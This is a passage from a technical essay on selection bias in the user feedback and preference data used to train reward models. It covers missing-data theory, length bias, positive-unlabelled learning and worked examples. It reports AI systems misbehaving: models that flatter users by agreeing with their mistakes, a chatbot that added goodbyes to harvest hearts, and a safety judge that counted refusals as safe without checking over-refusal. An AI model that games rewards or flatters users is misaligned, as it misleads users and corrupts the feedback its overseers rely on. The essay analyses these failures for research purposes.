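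Suppose a developer asks 20 users for a rating and all 20 reply, 15 of them favourably. Dissatisfied users refuse half of such requests, but this time none did. Because nothing is missing, realised MAR holds trivially, and the likelihood is that of 15 successes in 20. But if the developer repeated this many times and 75% of users were satisfied, a round would bring on average 15 favourable replies and 2.5 unfavourable ones, or about 86% favourable. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle disagreed in print over whether such complete data are MAR. Seaman and colleagues point out that Heitjan meant realised MAR, while Diggle meant everywhere MAR.

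For sampling-based inference in general, Rubin required that the observed data also be "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to MCAR for the pattern that occurred. Seaman and colleagues show that maximum-likelihood estimates and likelihood-ratio tests need only everywhere MAR plus distinctness, as long as the analyst computes standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood at the actual data. The expected curvature is unsafe because the usual formula averages over datasets as if no selection had taken place. They also stress that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the assumed selection model. An analyst who assumes MAR can therefore correctly deduce that selection is ignorable even if the assumption is false for the actual users.

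The definition of coarsening at random (CAR) in the previous section disregarded states with probability zero, but an analyst who is still estimating θ may not know which states those are. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, calls this definition weak CAR. Strong CAR requires a report to be equally likely in every state where it is true, including states with probability zero.

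One of his examples fits the reassuring reviewer exactly. Suppose the log contains one "not false", one "not rude" and one silence. Compare the hypothesis that every response is fine with the hypothesis that half are false, half are rude and none is fine. An analyst who ignores selection gives the three entries probability 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 under the second, and so finds four times as much support for the first.

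Weak CAR doesn't justify this. If all responses are fine, the reviewer might give each of the three reports a third of the time. If none is fine, the reviewer might give the one true reassurance two thirds of the time and otherwise stay silent. Each log entry has probability 1/3 in both cases, so we can't use the log to distinguish a perfect system from one that never gives a fine response.

Under strong CAR, the reviewer's habits can't depend on which hypothesis is true. A reviewer who gives each of the three reports a third of the time about fine responses must use the same rates for false ones, except for "not false", which isn't available. The reviewer must therefore say "false" in the remaining third of cases. The absence of bad news then counts against the second hypothesis, and the factor of four is correct. Jaeger shows that strong CAR implies distinctness, whereas weak CAR needs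 a further assumption, for instance that every state has positive probability. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies that assumption automatically, because σ never reaches 0 or 1.

### The identity for yes-or-no labels

The rule that selection multiplies the odds by the selection ratio follows from Bayes' rule for P(y | x, s = 1) in the first section. Write it once for y = 1 and once for y = 0, and divide one by the other. The overall chance of selection, P(s = 1 | x), cancels:

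P(y = 1 | x, s = 1) / P(y = 0 | x, s = 1) = [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x)] · [P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y = 0)].

The last bracket is the selection ratio, ρ(x). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds among selected items = true log-odds + log ρ(x).

Fithian and Hastie (2014) derive this in *Local case-control sampling*, while looking for efficient ways to subsample large datasets, and point out that the result holds whether or not the ratio varies with x. It matters for reward models because they learn log-odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that the first answer beats the second are r₁ − r₂, so log ρ(x) enters the difference in reward directly.

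If the ratio is one, the extra term is zero and selection does not bias the log-odds. The amount of feedback can still vary enormously between tasks. A developer may collect verdicts on half of all coding answers and on one poem in 10,000, provided that good and bad answers of each kind are equally likely to receive a verdict.

A constant ratio other than one adds the same amount everywhere. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which sample sick and healthy people at different rates. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains that a logistic regression fitted to such a sample consistently estimates every coefficient except the intercept. For ratings of single answers, every reward shifts equally, so the policy doesn't change, as the first section showed.

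In comparisons, y = 1 means the first answer won, so a constant ratio favours whichever answer came first. Suppose answer A beats answer B 75% of the time. Annotators see 1,000 comparisons with the two answers in random order, and the developer keeps 40% of the verdicts for the first answer and 20% of those for the second.

| Shown first | A wins | B wins | Kept, A wins | Kept, B wins | Odds for A |
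|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 375 | 125 | 150 | 25 | 6 |
| B | 375 | 125 | 75 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Both orders | 750 | 250 | 225 | 75 | 3 |

The true odds are 3. Each order alone gives the wrong odds, but a reward model that ignores position fits the bottom row, where the errors cancel exactly. If the interface had always put A first, perhaps because A came from the newer model, the reward model would have scored A too high by log 2.

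### When the ratio depends on the answer

Random order doesn't help if the ratio depends on something in the answers. Suppose raters compare a longer answer with a shorter one and have no preference about length, but submit 60% of the verdicts that favour the longer answer and only 20% of those that favour the shorter one. The ratio is 3 in favour of the longer answer, so it wins 75% of the submitted comparisons. The reward model then learns a gap of log 3, about 1.1, when the true gap is zero. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 3² = 9, so a system that used to give each answer half the time will give the longer one 90% of the time.

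Selection can also reverse a real preference. If the shorter answer truly wins 60% of comparisons, the longer answer's odds of winning are 2/3, but in the submitted data they are 2. Training on the true preference would cut the longer answer's share from 50% to 31%, whereas training on the submitted verdicts raises it to 80%.

The problem gets worse if the ratio grows with the difference in length. If it triples with every extra 100 words, log ρ is 1.1 times the difference in length, in hundreds of words. Because this is a difference between two scores, a reward model can reproduce it perfectly by adding 1.1 per 100 words to the true reward of each answer, so a good fit to the data would not reveal the problem. With β = 0.5, every 100 words multiplies an answer's odds by 9, and 400 words multiply them by 6,561. Only the true reward and the rarity of very long answers in the reference policy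 limit this effect, so the trained policy tends towards lengths that few raters compared.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same path from log-odds to behaviour, but the distortion they study is raters' preference for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds are positive. Selection adds the average of log ρ to the average log-odds, so raters who don't favour agreeing answers could produce the same reward model by submitting comparisons mainly when the agreeing answer wins.

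An agreeing answer can be favoured over most corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose it wins 60% of the time against nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good. Its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1. This average determines the direction of change under light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, the few answers with the highest rewards count for more and can reverse that direction.

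Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user put forward a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from a language model. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has, which is the second half of the mechanism. It doesn't show whether the bias came from what raters think or from which verdicts reached the training data.

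*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that superficial features such as verbosity correlate, on average, at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with those of humans. The paper traces the difference to artefacts in the training data. A selection ratio that varies with verbosity would produce such artefacts, and so would careless raters.

### When selection on the features still misleads

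Selection that depends on x alone leaves P(y | x) unchanged. But a trained model only approximates P(y | x), and which items are selected affects where the approximation is good.

Suppose now that the raters who favour long answers prefer the longer answer by 3 to 1, however large the difference in length, and that the data contain equally good brief, medium and long answers. The longer answer then wins 75% of every kind of comparison. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce this, because the gap between brief and long has to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. If the developer collects only comparisons between neighbouring lengths, the model scores long answers 2.2 above brief ones. If the developer collects only comparisons of brief with long, the gap is 1.1, and with equal numbers of all three comparisons it is about 1.5. With β = 0.5, the odds of a long answer over a brief one rise by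 a factor of 81 when only neighbouring lengths are compared and by a factor of 9 when only brief and long are, though the raters behave identically.

Even perfectly faithful verdicts can mislead a model that is too simple. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in which three responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts out uniform and has a single parameter, which raises the probability of a₁ and lowers that of a₂, or the reverse. If nearly all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, the data correctly show that a₁ is better than a₃. The policy can fit this only by raising the probability of a₁, which lowers that of a₂, the best response. After training, a₁ is more probable than a₂, and the policy's average reward is lower than before training.

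Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO weights its errors on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy can represent the true rewards exactly, the weights don't affect the best fit, because it has no errors to weight. Their analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to where it started. A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, but no real model can represent every possible reward function either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that the DPO solution depends on how the chosen and rejected responses are distributed, and can be far from the RLHF solution.

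A constant selection ratio can also distort the estimates of a misspecified model. Fithian and Hastie imagine a rare disease that runs in some families. Oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the analyst's model allows only one effect for all. In the full population, almost all cases occur among people with a family history, so they largely determine the fit, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. A sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people raises everyone's log-odds of disease by 3.8. The risk among people without a family history is then large enough to affect the fit, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds by 0.44. The same would happen to a reward model with a single effect for jokes if jokes improved some kinds of answer and spoiled others.

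A lack of overlap can also cause problems. Overlap means that every kind of item in the target population has a positive chance of selection. For kinds that are never selected, P(y | x) is still well defined, but it can't be estimated from the data alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, observe that requiring overlap for every possible text would be hopeless, since no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them. They suggest requiring it for the features that raters care about. For example, if complete answers in the data are never concise, the data can't separate the value of completeness from that of length.

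They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and generated the preference labels from it. They then built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, and tested reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

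| Correlation in training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first row of results would see almost no problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is close to what an ordinary user of the dataset would get. These experiments had little overlap but always some, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that unlimited data would in principle close the gap. Unlimited data wouldn't help if there were no overlap at all.

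### Which judge sees which answer

So far each item has had one relevant judge. In practice people disagree, and the person who rates an answer is usually the one who asked the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem, in which each prompt and pair of answers is a treatment assigned to a rater and the rater's choice is the outcome. Every rater has a potential verdict on every possible pair, but the data include only the verdict on the pair that rater received.

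Interpreting observed preferences causally requires two assumptions besides overlap. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the rater's potential verdict on that pair. Unconfoundedness means that pairs are assigned independently of the potential verdicts, and it fails if the same trait affects both what people ask and what they like. For example, medical experts might ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do.

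An invented example shows how this relates to the selection ratio. Suppose 10% of users are experts, and experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, against 20% for everyone else. Across all users, the technical answer would win 26% of comparisons. But half of the experts' prompts lead to a choice between a technical and a plain answer, and only 5% of other users' prompts do. Out of 1,000 prompts, one from each user, experts then judge 50 such pairs and others judge 45, and the technical answer wins 49 of the 95, or 52%. All the ratings are honest, but a user who would favour the technical answer was about three times as likely to be asked as one who wouldn't, so confounding has produced a selection ratio of about 3. Within each group the ratio is 1, so a developer who records expertise can remove the error.

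Whether it is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If only experts will ever ask such questions, their verdicts may be the right ones to learn from, and the population average of 26% is irrelevant. It becomes a problem when a reward model applies the experts' preferences to answers for everyone else.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated such a transfer with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. Using synthetic labels for the missing combinations, they varied how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always. They gave the reward models the rater's goal as an input. When goal and prompt type always matched in training, all three of their designs did well on new matching examples, but their accuracy on mismatched ones fell to just below 55%,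 compared with 50% for guessing. All three improved when the training data included some mismatched examples. A design with separate outputs for the two goals then did better than a plain one, and training it to disregard the type of prompt helped further. So a better architecture can make more of limited overlap, but it couldn't make up for having none. Real users don't label their goals, so the practical problem is harder than the simulated one.

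Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they didn't test, that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. A user who writes a prompt containing a mistake and then rates the answers may reward agreement simply because they share the mistake.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating prompts and answers to a representative group of raters as the gold standard. Random allocation breaks the link between what people ask and what they like, but raters can still choose which verdicts to submit. For example, a rater could withhold the verdict whenever they prefer the shorter answer.

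## Users who decide for themselves whether to give feedback

Paid annotators usually have to judge whatever they receive, but chatbot users choose whether to rate an answer. Their choice depends partly on what they thought of the answer, so their ratings are missing not at random (MNAR).

How much an analyst can learn from the log depends on the interface. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, they can count positive and negative ratings, but these two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the chance that a satisfied user responds, and the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Hearts, copies and shares provide less information because the log can't distinguish dissatisfied users from satisfied users who do nothing. The analyst then has only one number from which to work out both the share of satisfied users and the chance that a satisfied user responds.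 In both cases, the analyst needs information from outside the log.

### Estimating quality from thumbs

Let p be the share of answers that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The log of the thousand answers in the first section contained 8 positive and 20 negative ratings, which gives

p · a = 0.008 and (1 − p) · b = 0.020.

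Every p from 0.8% to 98% solves these equations with some pair of response rates. A few of the solutions are:

| Satisfied users (p) | Satisfied users who rate (a) | Dissatisfied users who rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.8% | 40% |

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several ways of dealing with this on simulated users, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and called an answer good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. A clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics. In each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn from the range 2% to 12%, and dissatisfied users responded up to 10 times as often. All ratings were truthful. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

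| Method | Assumption about who responds | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Everyone equally | 26% | |
| Inverse weighting | Depends on topic only | 38% | |
| Basic Bayesian model | Depends on topic only | 36% | 33–40% |
| Global model | Depends on verdict, with one quality level for all topics | 37% | 19–59% |
| Enhanced model | Depends on verdict, in the same way for all topics | 85% | 83–86% |
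| Hierarchical model, vague priors | Depends on topic and verdict | 30% | 14–53% |
| Hierarchical model, informed priors | Depends on topic and verdict | 55% | 38–72% |

Inverse weighting usually means counting each rating in inverse proportion to the chance that the user gave it. Here the analyst can estimate that chance only for a whole topic. If a topic has 100 conversations and 10 ratings, 3 of them positive, each rating counts ten times and the positive share stays at 30%. The weights give each topic its proper share of the total, but they can't correct for unhappy users being over-represented within a topic.

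The enhanced model allows for unhappy users, and it has enough equations to solve for its unknowns because it assumes that the two response rates are the same in all 18 topics. In the simulation, the rates differed between topics, and the model's estimate was 22 points too high, with a very narrow interval. The hierarchical model drops that assumption, so it again has only two statistics per topic for three unknowns. With vague priors, its estimate was 30%.

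Only the informed model's interval contains the truth. That model has the same structure, plus priors that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Both priors are loose, with one standard deviation covering roughly 4–11% and 1.4–4.6 times. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates. The informed model's interval contained the truth every time, though it was typically 40 points wide. The basic model's interval was typically 6 points wide and never contained the truth.

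These priors suit the simulator remarkably well. It draws satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2–12%, so their average is 7%. It draws the ratio between the two groups from 1–10 on a logarithmic scale, so the median is 3.2, not far from 2.5. When Morandi and Viswanathan changed the maximum ratio but kept the priors, the errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Maximum ratio | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
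|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Raw average | 2.5 | 18 | 36 | 43 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.2 | 12 | 25 | 31 |
| Informed model | 12.5 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The informed model is clearly better than the others when dissatisfied users respond more often, and its errors grow slowly as the true ratio moves away from the prior. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, it introduces an error of 12.5 points, while inverse weighting has almost no error. An operator can't tell from the log whether dissatisfied users respond more often. Comparing the models' fit doesn't help much either, because the basic and informed models predicted the observed ratings about equally well.

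It is harder to say where a real operator would get the priors. Morandi and Viswanathan say that the figures on a dashboard are enough. They suggest setting a to twice the number of positive ratings per conversation, and b/a to the ratio of negative to positive ratings. Both values follow from assuming that about half of all answers are good. They argue that this isn't circular, because their priors are wide enough to allow for any true share of good answers between 30% and 70%.

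But the shortcut makes the estimate equal to the initial guess. If a is set to twice the rate of positive ratings, then p, which is that rate divided by a, is 1/2 whatever the dashboard shows. Somebody who began by guessing 80% would have got 80%. For the thousand answers, the shortcut sets a to 1.6% and b/a to 2.5, which is the second row of the first table, although the third row is the correct one. Wide priors rightly make the interval wide, but they don't give the operator a reason to believe its centre.

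The method makes more sense for tracking changes. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend calibrating once and then leaving the priors unchanged as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. If users' habits are stable, a later rise in the share of positive ratings would then indicate a real improvement. To measure the level itself, the operator needs to know the quality of some conversations that users didn't select. They mention checking against a small set of human-labeled conversations.

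Two other features of the simulation limit how well its results apply to deployed systems. Users rated 16.7% of conversations, compared with the 0.5–5% that the paper gives as usual. The clustering algorithm also could not assign 49% of the answers to a topic, so Morandi and Viswanathan discarded them. They argue that forcing these answers into topics would have made the estimates less reliable. But unusual requests may well get worse answers than common ones, and an operator who discarded those answers would be estimating only the quality of the rest.

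The first section's figures for a deployed system (34% before correction and 83% after) come from an earlier filing, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. It is a defensive publication, which puts a method on record so that nobody else can patent it. Morandi and Viswanathan identify the filing's core method as their basic model, which missed the truth in all 50 simulations. The 83% is best read as an example of how much a correction can change an estimate, and is weak evidence of how good the deployed system was.

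### Learning from copies and silence

A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have disliked it, or may have read it, been satisfied and moved on. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as bad will mislabel many good ones.

Researchers call the general problem positive-unlabelled learning, which means training a classifier on some confirmed positives and many unlabelled examples that could be positive or negative. Standard methods assume that all positives are equally likely to be labelled. If 10% of satisfied users copy an answer, whatever the topic, the copy rate is a tenth of the satisfaction rate. The developer can then rank answers correctly by how often users copy them, and can calculate the satisfaction rate if they know the 10% figure.

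Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that this assumption is wrong for chatbots. Users may copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly remark, even one they like. Differences between prompts in how often users copy the answers do limited harm, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. The danger arises when users tend to copy one kind of answer to a prompt more than another, as with a block of code and a prose explanation.

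Their method, ImplicitRM, adds a second unknown to each answer, which is whether the user is "active", meaning they would copy the answer if they liked it. This divides answers into four groups. The last two columns of the table show how many of 1,000 answers of one kind might fall into each group.

| Group | Satisfied? | Active? | Copied? | 60% satisfied, 10% active | 20% satisfied, 30% active |
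|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 40 | 240 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 540 | 140 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 360 | 560 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates p, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates e, the probability that the user is active. The method assumes that, given the text, the two are independent. A copied answer must belong to the first group. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user was satisfied anyway:

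w = p(1 − e) / (1 − pe).

The standard loss for a reward model of this kind is −log p for a good answer and −log(1 − p) for a bad one. ImplicitRM uses −log p for every copied answer. For an uncopied answer, it gives −log p a weight of w and −log(1 − p) a weight of 1 − w. The network for e has a matching loss, with weights for active and passive. Training alternates between computing the weights from the current networks and updating the networks with those weights.

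Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would get if they knew every user's verdict. They show that if w is the true probability that a user who didn't copy the answer was satisfied, then averaging over copied and uncopied answers gives the true probability of satisfaction, and therefore the ideal loss.

The trouble is the "if". Computing w correctly requires the correct p, which is what the method is meant to find. Both of the last two columns in the table predict that users copy 6% of answers, so no amount of copying data can distinguish them. Nor does the training procedure. If the networks currently say 60% and 10%, the method counts the 60 copied answers and 540 of the uncopied ones as satisfactory. That makes 600 out of 1,000, and it confirms the 60%. If they say 20% and 30%, it counts 60 and 140, and confirms the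 20%. In general, if the copy rate is pe, the updated estimate is

pe + (1 − pe) · w = pe + p(1 − e) = p.

The theorem is true, but it doesn't guarantee that training will arrive at the correct pair of numbers, because every pair with the right product reproduces itself.

The two networks are even interchangeable. They have the same inputs and architecture, and their losses are symmetric, so swapping the names "satisfied" and "active" would leave the training procedure unchanged. Nothing in the objective makes the first network learn satisfaction and the second learn activity. Separating them requires something else, such as knowledge of how often satisfied users copy, or a restriction on how e can vary.

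The experiments still went well. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit scores, converted them to good or bad, and hid most of the information to imitate copying. They measured how well each method's rewards predicted the original labels using R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
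| Naive: uncopied means bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best propensity-based method | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best positive-unlabelled or noisy-label method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain over the naive method comes from recognising that uncopied answers may be good, which existing positive-unlabelled methods already do. The propensity-based methods adjusted for different chances of feedback but still had to treat uncopied answers as bad. ImplicitRM's advantage over the best competitor is consistent but much smaller, at 0.03 to 0.05.

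It is also doubtful whether that advantage comes from handling selection bias. In the simulation, Wang and colleagues removed positive labels from good answers at random, so every good answer had the same chance of keeping its label. They criticise standard positive-unlabelled learning for making this same assumption. The experiments didn't test cases where users are more likely to respond to one good answer than another, such as copying a code block but not an equally good explanation. By default, the networks also used a language model already trained as a reward model on human preferences, although ImplicitRM beat the naive method by a wide margin on ordinary language models too.

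The last test used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to train two chat models. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, 84% of the larger chat model's responses were safe with the naive reward model, 91% with the best competing method and 93% with ImplicitRM. On a second set, WildGuardMix, the figures were 77%, 84% and 88%.

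Better rewards led to safer responses. However, the judge counted refusals as safe, and Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether the models also refused harmless requests. The simulated users could only "copy" a response that the dataset rated as less harmful, whereas real users have different tastes.

### Training on live reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on real users' reactions. Those users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a valid one, and the model learned to penalise valid refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

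Their reward model, P[Love], is the naive method of the previous table, with hearts in place of copies. They raised the proportion of hearts in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%. If they sampled within each class at random, this increases the log-odds of a heart by 4.7 for every message and doesn't change how the messages rank. But the model learns to rank messages by how likely users are to appreciate them multiplied by how likely users who do are to give a heart.

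Users often gave a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users may have liked these messages more, but they may also have been responding to the whole conversation, or just have found the end of it a natural moment to react. A model that says "bye" more often can therefore get the reward even when the conversation wasn't good.

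Han and colleagues tested three versions of a chat model on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. The versions differed only in the weight given to P[Love] in training.

| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes included a goodbye in every message, especially when the user's request was unclear. Both trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their messages also became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

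The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It could mean that more users were satisfied, or that satisfied users clicked more often. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] scores predicted the rate of hearts across ten earlier model versions, with a correlation of 0.95. This shows that the reward model predicts hearts well, but not which explanation accounts for the increase. Han and colleagues don't claim to have optimised satisfaction itself.

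Some of their evidence comes from data other than hearts. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of their messages on the first day were more likely to be active in the second week, with 8% higher odds for every 10 percentage points. But people who like a chatbot may both react more and stay longer, so this doesn't show that a model trained to get hearts will keep its users. The helpfulness score, which came from annotators' preferences, went down. To measure satisfaction separately from clicking, the company would have had to ask a random sample of users in each group how satisfied they were.

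Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious. They trained classifiers to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only those for continuing and for thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, relied mainly on annotators' preferences, and called the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

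Unlike the other four signals, whether a user continues the conversation has a value for every message, so users can't bias the data by choosing whether to give feedback. But continuing can mean different things. Someone who chats for fun and keeps going is probably enjoying it, while someone who asks how to reset a password and keeps going may not have received a useful answer.

Nie and colleagues also had a failure with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences about user traffic. It scored their twelfth version higher more than 70% of the time, but that version used far too many emojis, and real engagement fell. Optimising any imperfect reward can cause this kind of failure, so a bad outcome after training on user reactions doesn't by itself show that selection caused it.

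The same caution applies to the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it published a longer account. The update had combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the new reward from thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

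OpenAI names user ratings as one likely contributor among several. It gives no figures for how much each change contributed, and neither account discusses which users chose to rate. The complaint about short-term feedback suggests that users' immediate ratings didn't match what they would want in the long run, a separate problem that would remain even if every user gave a rating.

User reactions also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched it, which the company later called the wrong decision. In its trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the same kind of self-selected rating is used both to train a model and to approve it, the approval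 step may not reveal a bias introduced in training. OpenAI proposed, among other remedies, an additional test phase for users who opt in to give direct feedback. This may well produce more detailed comments, but the volunteers will again be a self-selected group.

### What users know that other judges miss

A developer might therefore prefer to ignore user feedback and have an AI model judge a random sample of conversations, so that every sampled conversation gets a judgment. Some research on written feedback seemed to support this. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined what users say after an unsatisfactory answer, such as that they wanted a clarification. Using the content of these remarks improved a model's performance on short questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

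Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and the AI judges failed to detect this. They began with answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had a model introduce an error into each, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. They did this in four ways, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. Another model then revised each answer, once with simulated feedback explaining the problem and once without. They also ran the test on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained or corrected the model. A judge that could see the feedback decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

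| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a strong AI model compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. They considered only cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time with planted errors and 34% of the time with real complaints. The judge could also declare a tie, so these figures can't be compared directly with guessing, but it often failed to prefer the only answer that worked. In a further test, a model was worse at judging the problems it couldn't fix without help, which may explain these failures.

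The results for planted errors are more convincing. The judge and human annotators agreed well on whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For real complaints, their agreement was weak, at 0.24. The judge was then mainly checking whether a revision responded to the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint can do that more easily.

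A thumbs-down also contains much less information than a written complaint. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is feedback that the answer is wrong, with no further detail. On a smaller set of planted errors, this feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 90% for the large model and from 49% to 60% for the small one, but the simulated feedback was always correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits from training on feedback, though they only tested revising individual answers.

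Their findings show that a complaint can reveal a fault that an AI judge would overlook, but not that the complaints a developer receives are a fair sample of the faults, so they are compatible with the points above about selection. Users had chosen to write the real complaints in the study, and a model had then removed about half of them as irrelevant to other users, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan.

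Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are rude and another 100 leave out a necessary step. Users complain about 20% of the rude answers but only 2% of the incomplete ones, because most people who get stuck look elsewhere. All 22 complaints are accurate and worth acting on, but 20 are about rudeness, so a model trained on the corrections will get ten times as many examples of fixing rudeness as of fixing missing steps. An AI judge that reads all 1,000 answers would avoid this imbalance, but it may miss omitted steps that a user discovered by trying to follow the instructions.

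## Preference data filtered after collection

Datasets from paid annotators have fewer gaps than logs of user feedback, but curators usually filter them before training. They may drop ties, keep only pairs on which several annotators agree, exclude annotators who seem unreliable, or discard a model's outputs unless they pass a check. Each of these filters selects data based on the verdict or something related to it. But the curator, unlike the operator of a feedback button, knows the selection rule and often still has the discarded data, so we can work out how some filters affect the scores.

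### What unanimity does to the scores

Suppose three annotators judge a pair independently, and each prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.7. All three choose A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all three choose B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. A curator who requires unanimity keeps 37% of such pairs, and A wins 93% of those.

The selection ratio shows where the extra 23 points come from. Take the first annotator's verdict as the label. If it is A, the pair survives when the other two also say A, which has probability 0.49. If it is B, the pair survives with probability 0.09. The ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, so log ρ is twice the true log-odds. Adding it to the true log-odds gives exactly three times the right value:

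log(0.343/0.027) = 3 · log(0.7/0.3) = 2.54, compared with a true value of 0.85.

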